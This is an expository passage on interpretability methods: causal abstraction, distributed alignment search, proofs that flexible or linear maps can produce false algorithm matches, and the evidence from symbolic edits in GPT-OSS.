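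In a trained network, Geiger and other co-workers found no groups of units that matched the algorithm in this way. They found a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, much as Smolensky had done to describe a layer by concepts instead of units. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that swapping the chosen coordinates between inputs makes the network produce the algorithm's answers. It then measures how often this works on new pairs of inputs.

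Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which changes of coordinates one allows. They report that linear changes have been enough to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and several other tasks. In 2025 they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear change, though there was an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

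### When any network matches any algorithm

With no limit on the change of coordinates, causal abstraction says almost nothing about a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as strings of text can.
- Each layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
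- In each layer, there is a hidden state for every possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose the algorithm has one variable, and the new coordinates of a hidden state are that variable's value and a label for the input. Replacing the value with a different one from another input gives a pair of coordinates that no input produces by itself. The map from coordinates to hidden states can therefore send this pair to any unused hidden state, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Such a map works like a lookup table, so the match is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

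Flexible maps can do this in practice too. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on the task with two pairs and compared rotations with a nonlinear map, which was a reversible neural network. With rotations, the match was clearly worse in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, the match was almost perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

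They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the two names appear. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, and a model with 410 million began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet the nonlinear map gave a perfect match for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these networks violate the theorem's last condition. A flexible map can therefore supply an ability that the network lacks.

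The experiments also have limits. No map got much above 50% for an algorithm that stored the first object, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. On the language task, the map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training sentences. A real variable for the order of names should work for any names, so testing on new ones is a good way to detect a map that has memorised its examples.

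Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant concepts linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more successful roughly as the model itself improved, while complex maps succeeded from the start. They find this suggestive but can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that the choice of map should depend on what the explanation is for, and stress prediction and generalisation.

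### Linear maps can mislead too

If the map must be linear, the general proof no longer applies, but some false matches remain. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that has one added unit, which records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything.

An example shows how a linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb. Let g be the added unit's value, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be a value that makes the verb plural when positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1. Define coordinates u = g and v = n − 2g. For "man", u is −1 and v is 1. Setting u to 1, its value for "woman", and keeping v at 1 gives g = 1 and n = v + 2u = 3, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". This happens because holding v fixed forces n to change along with g, even though the model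 never connects gender with number.

Ordinary models lack this added unit, but they contain directions that distinguish inputs and other directions that control outputs. *Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can connect two such directions if the groups of inputs are far enough apart, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model Pythia-1b, the researchers rotated the hidden state and then applied a linear map to only two coordinates. This was enough to make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

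Unlike that result, another of their examples looks plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that the last digits carry a 1. If so, replacing this value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. The researchers then deleted the two directions it had found. The model's accuracy at addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that addition hardly depended on the two directions, even though they could control the answer. It isn't proof, because a model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same carry signal could also be made to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

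When the researchers looked for a real feature (the subject's grammatical number), the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the direction that controlled the verb. In the false cases, the two directions were perpendicular.

### What each test supports

| Test | Success supports | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole state | The description contains what later layers need | Whether they use all of it |
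| Editing one part | The output depends on that part as predicted | Which directions in the edit matter |
| Predicting withheld combinations | Roles and fillers combine by a general rule | Whether the network can handle new combinations |
| Swapping a variable found by search | Someone can control the output this way | Whether the network normally does |
| Deleting a part | The network needs it, if performance falls | What the part computes |

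DISCOVER's edits are less likely to rely on false matches than those of distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search looks for coordinates that produce the desired outputs, so it can find coordinates that do so only by accident. DISCOVER is fitted to the hidden vectors alone, without the desired outputs, so it doesn't select directions for their effect on the answer. An edit that moves "polite" may still include directions that don't affect the model's output.

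This makes the GPT-OSS edits some of the best evidence that a network's behaviour depends on symbolic structure. They show that the behaviour depends on representations with parts, but they don't show that the model follows symbolic rules. The equation doesn't describe how GPT-OSS multiplies two numbers or draws a conclusion from two premises.

The edits that failed are harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues take an average success rate of 90.3% as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. But some failures may come from the symbolic description rather than the model. For example, McCoy and colleagues assumed the same roles in all 25 layers, which they acknowledge is probably wrong. Better roles might raise the success rate, so the 9.7% failure rate doesn't measure how far GPT-OSS departs from a symbol system.

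When a simple algorithm predicts a network almost perfectly, Geiger and colleagues note that one can either add the exceptions to the algorithm, which makes it exact, or keep it simple and treat them as the network's errors. Suppose that, in the task with two pairs, a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An exact algorithm would contain a special rule for that pair, so the network's answer would not count as a mistake. With the simple algorithm, one would attribute the wrong answer to the network misrepresenting the pair. Geiger and colleagues think the simple algorithm may be more useful for prediction, even though, strictly speaking, the network implements the exact one.
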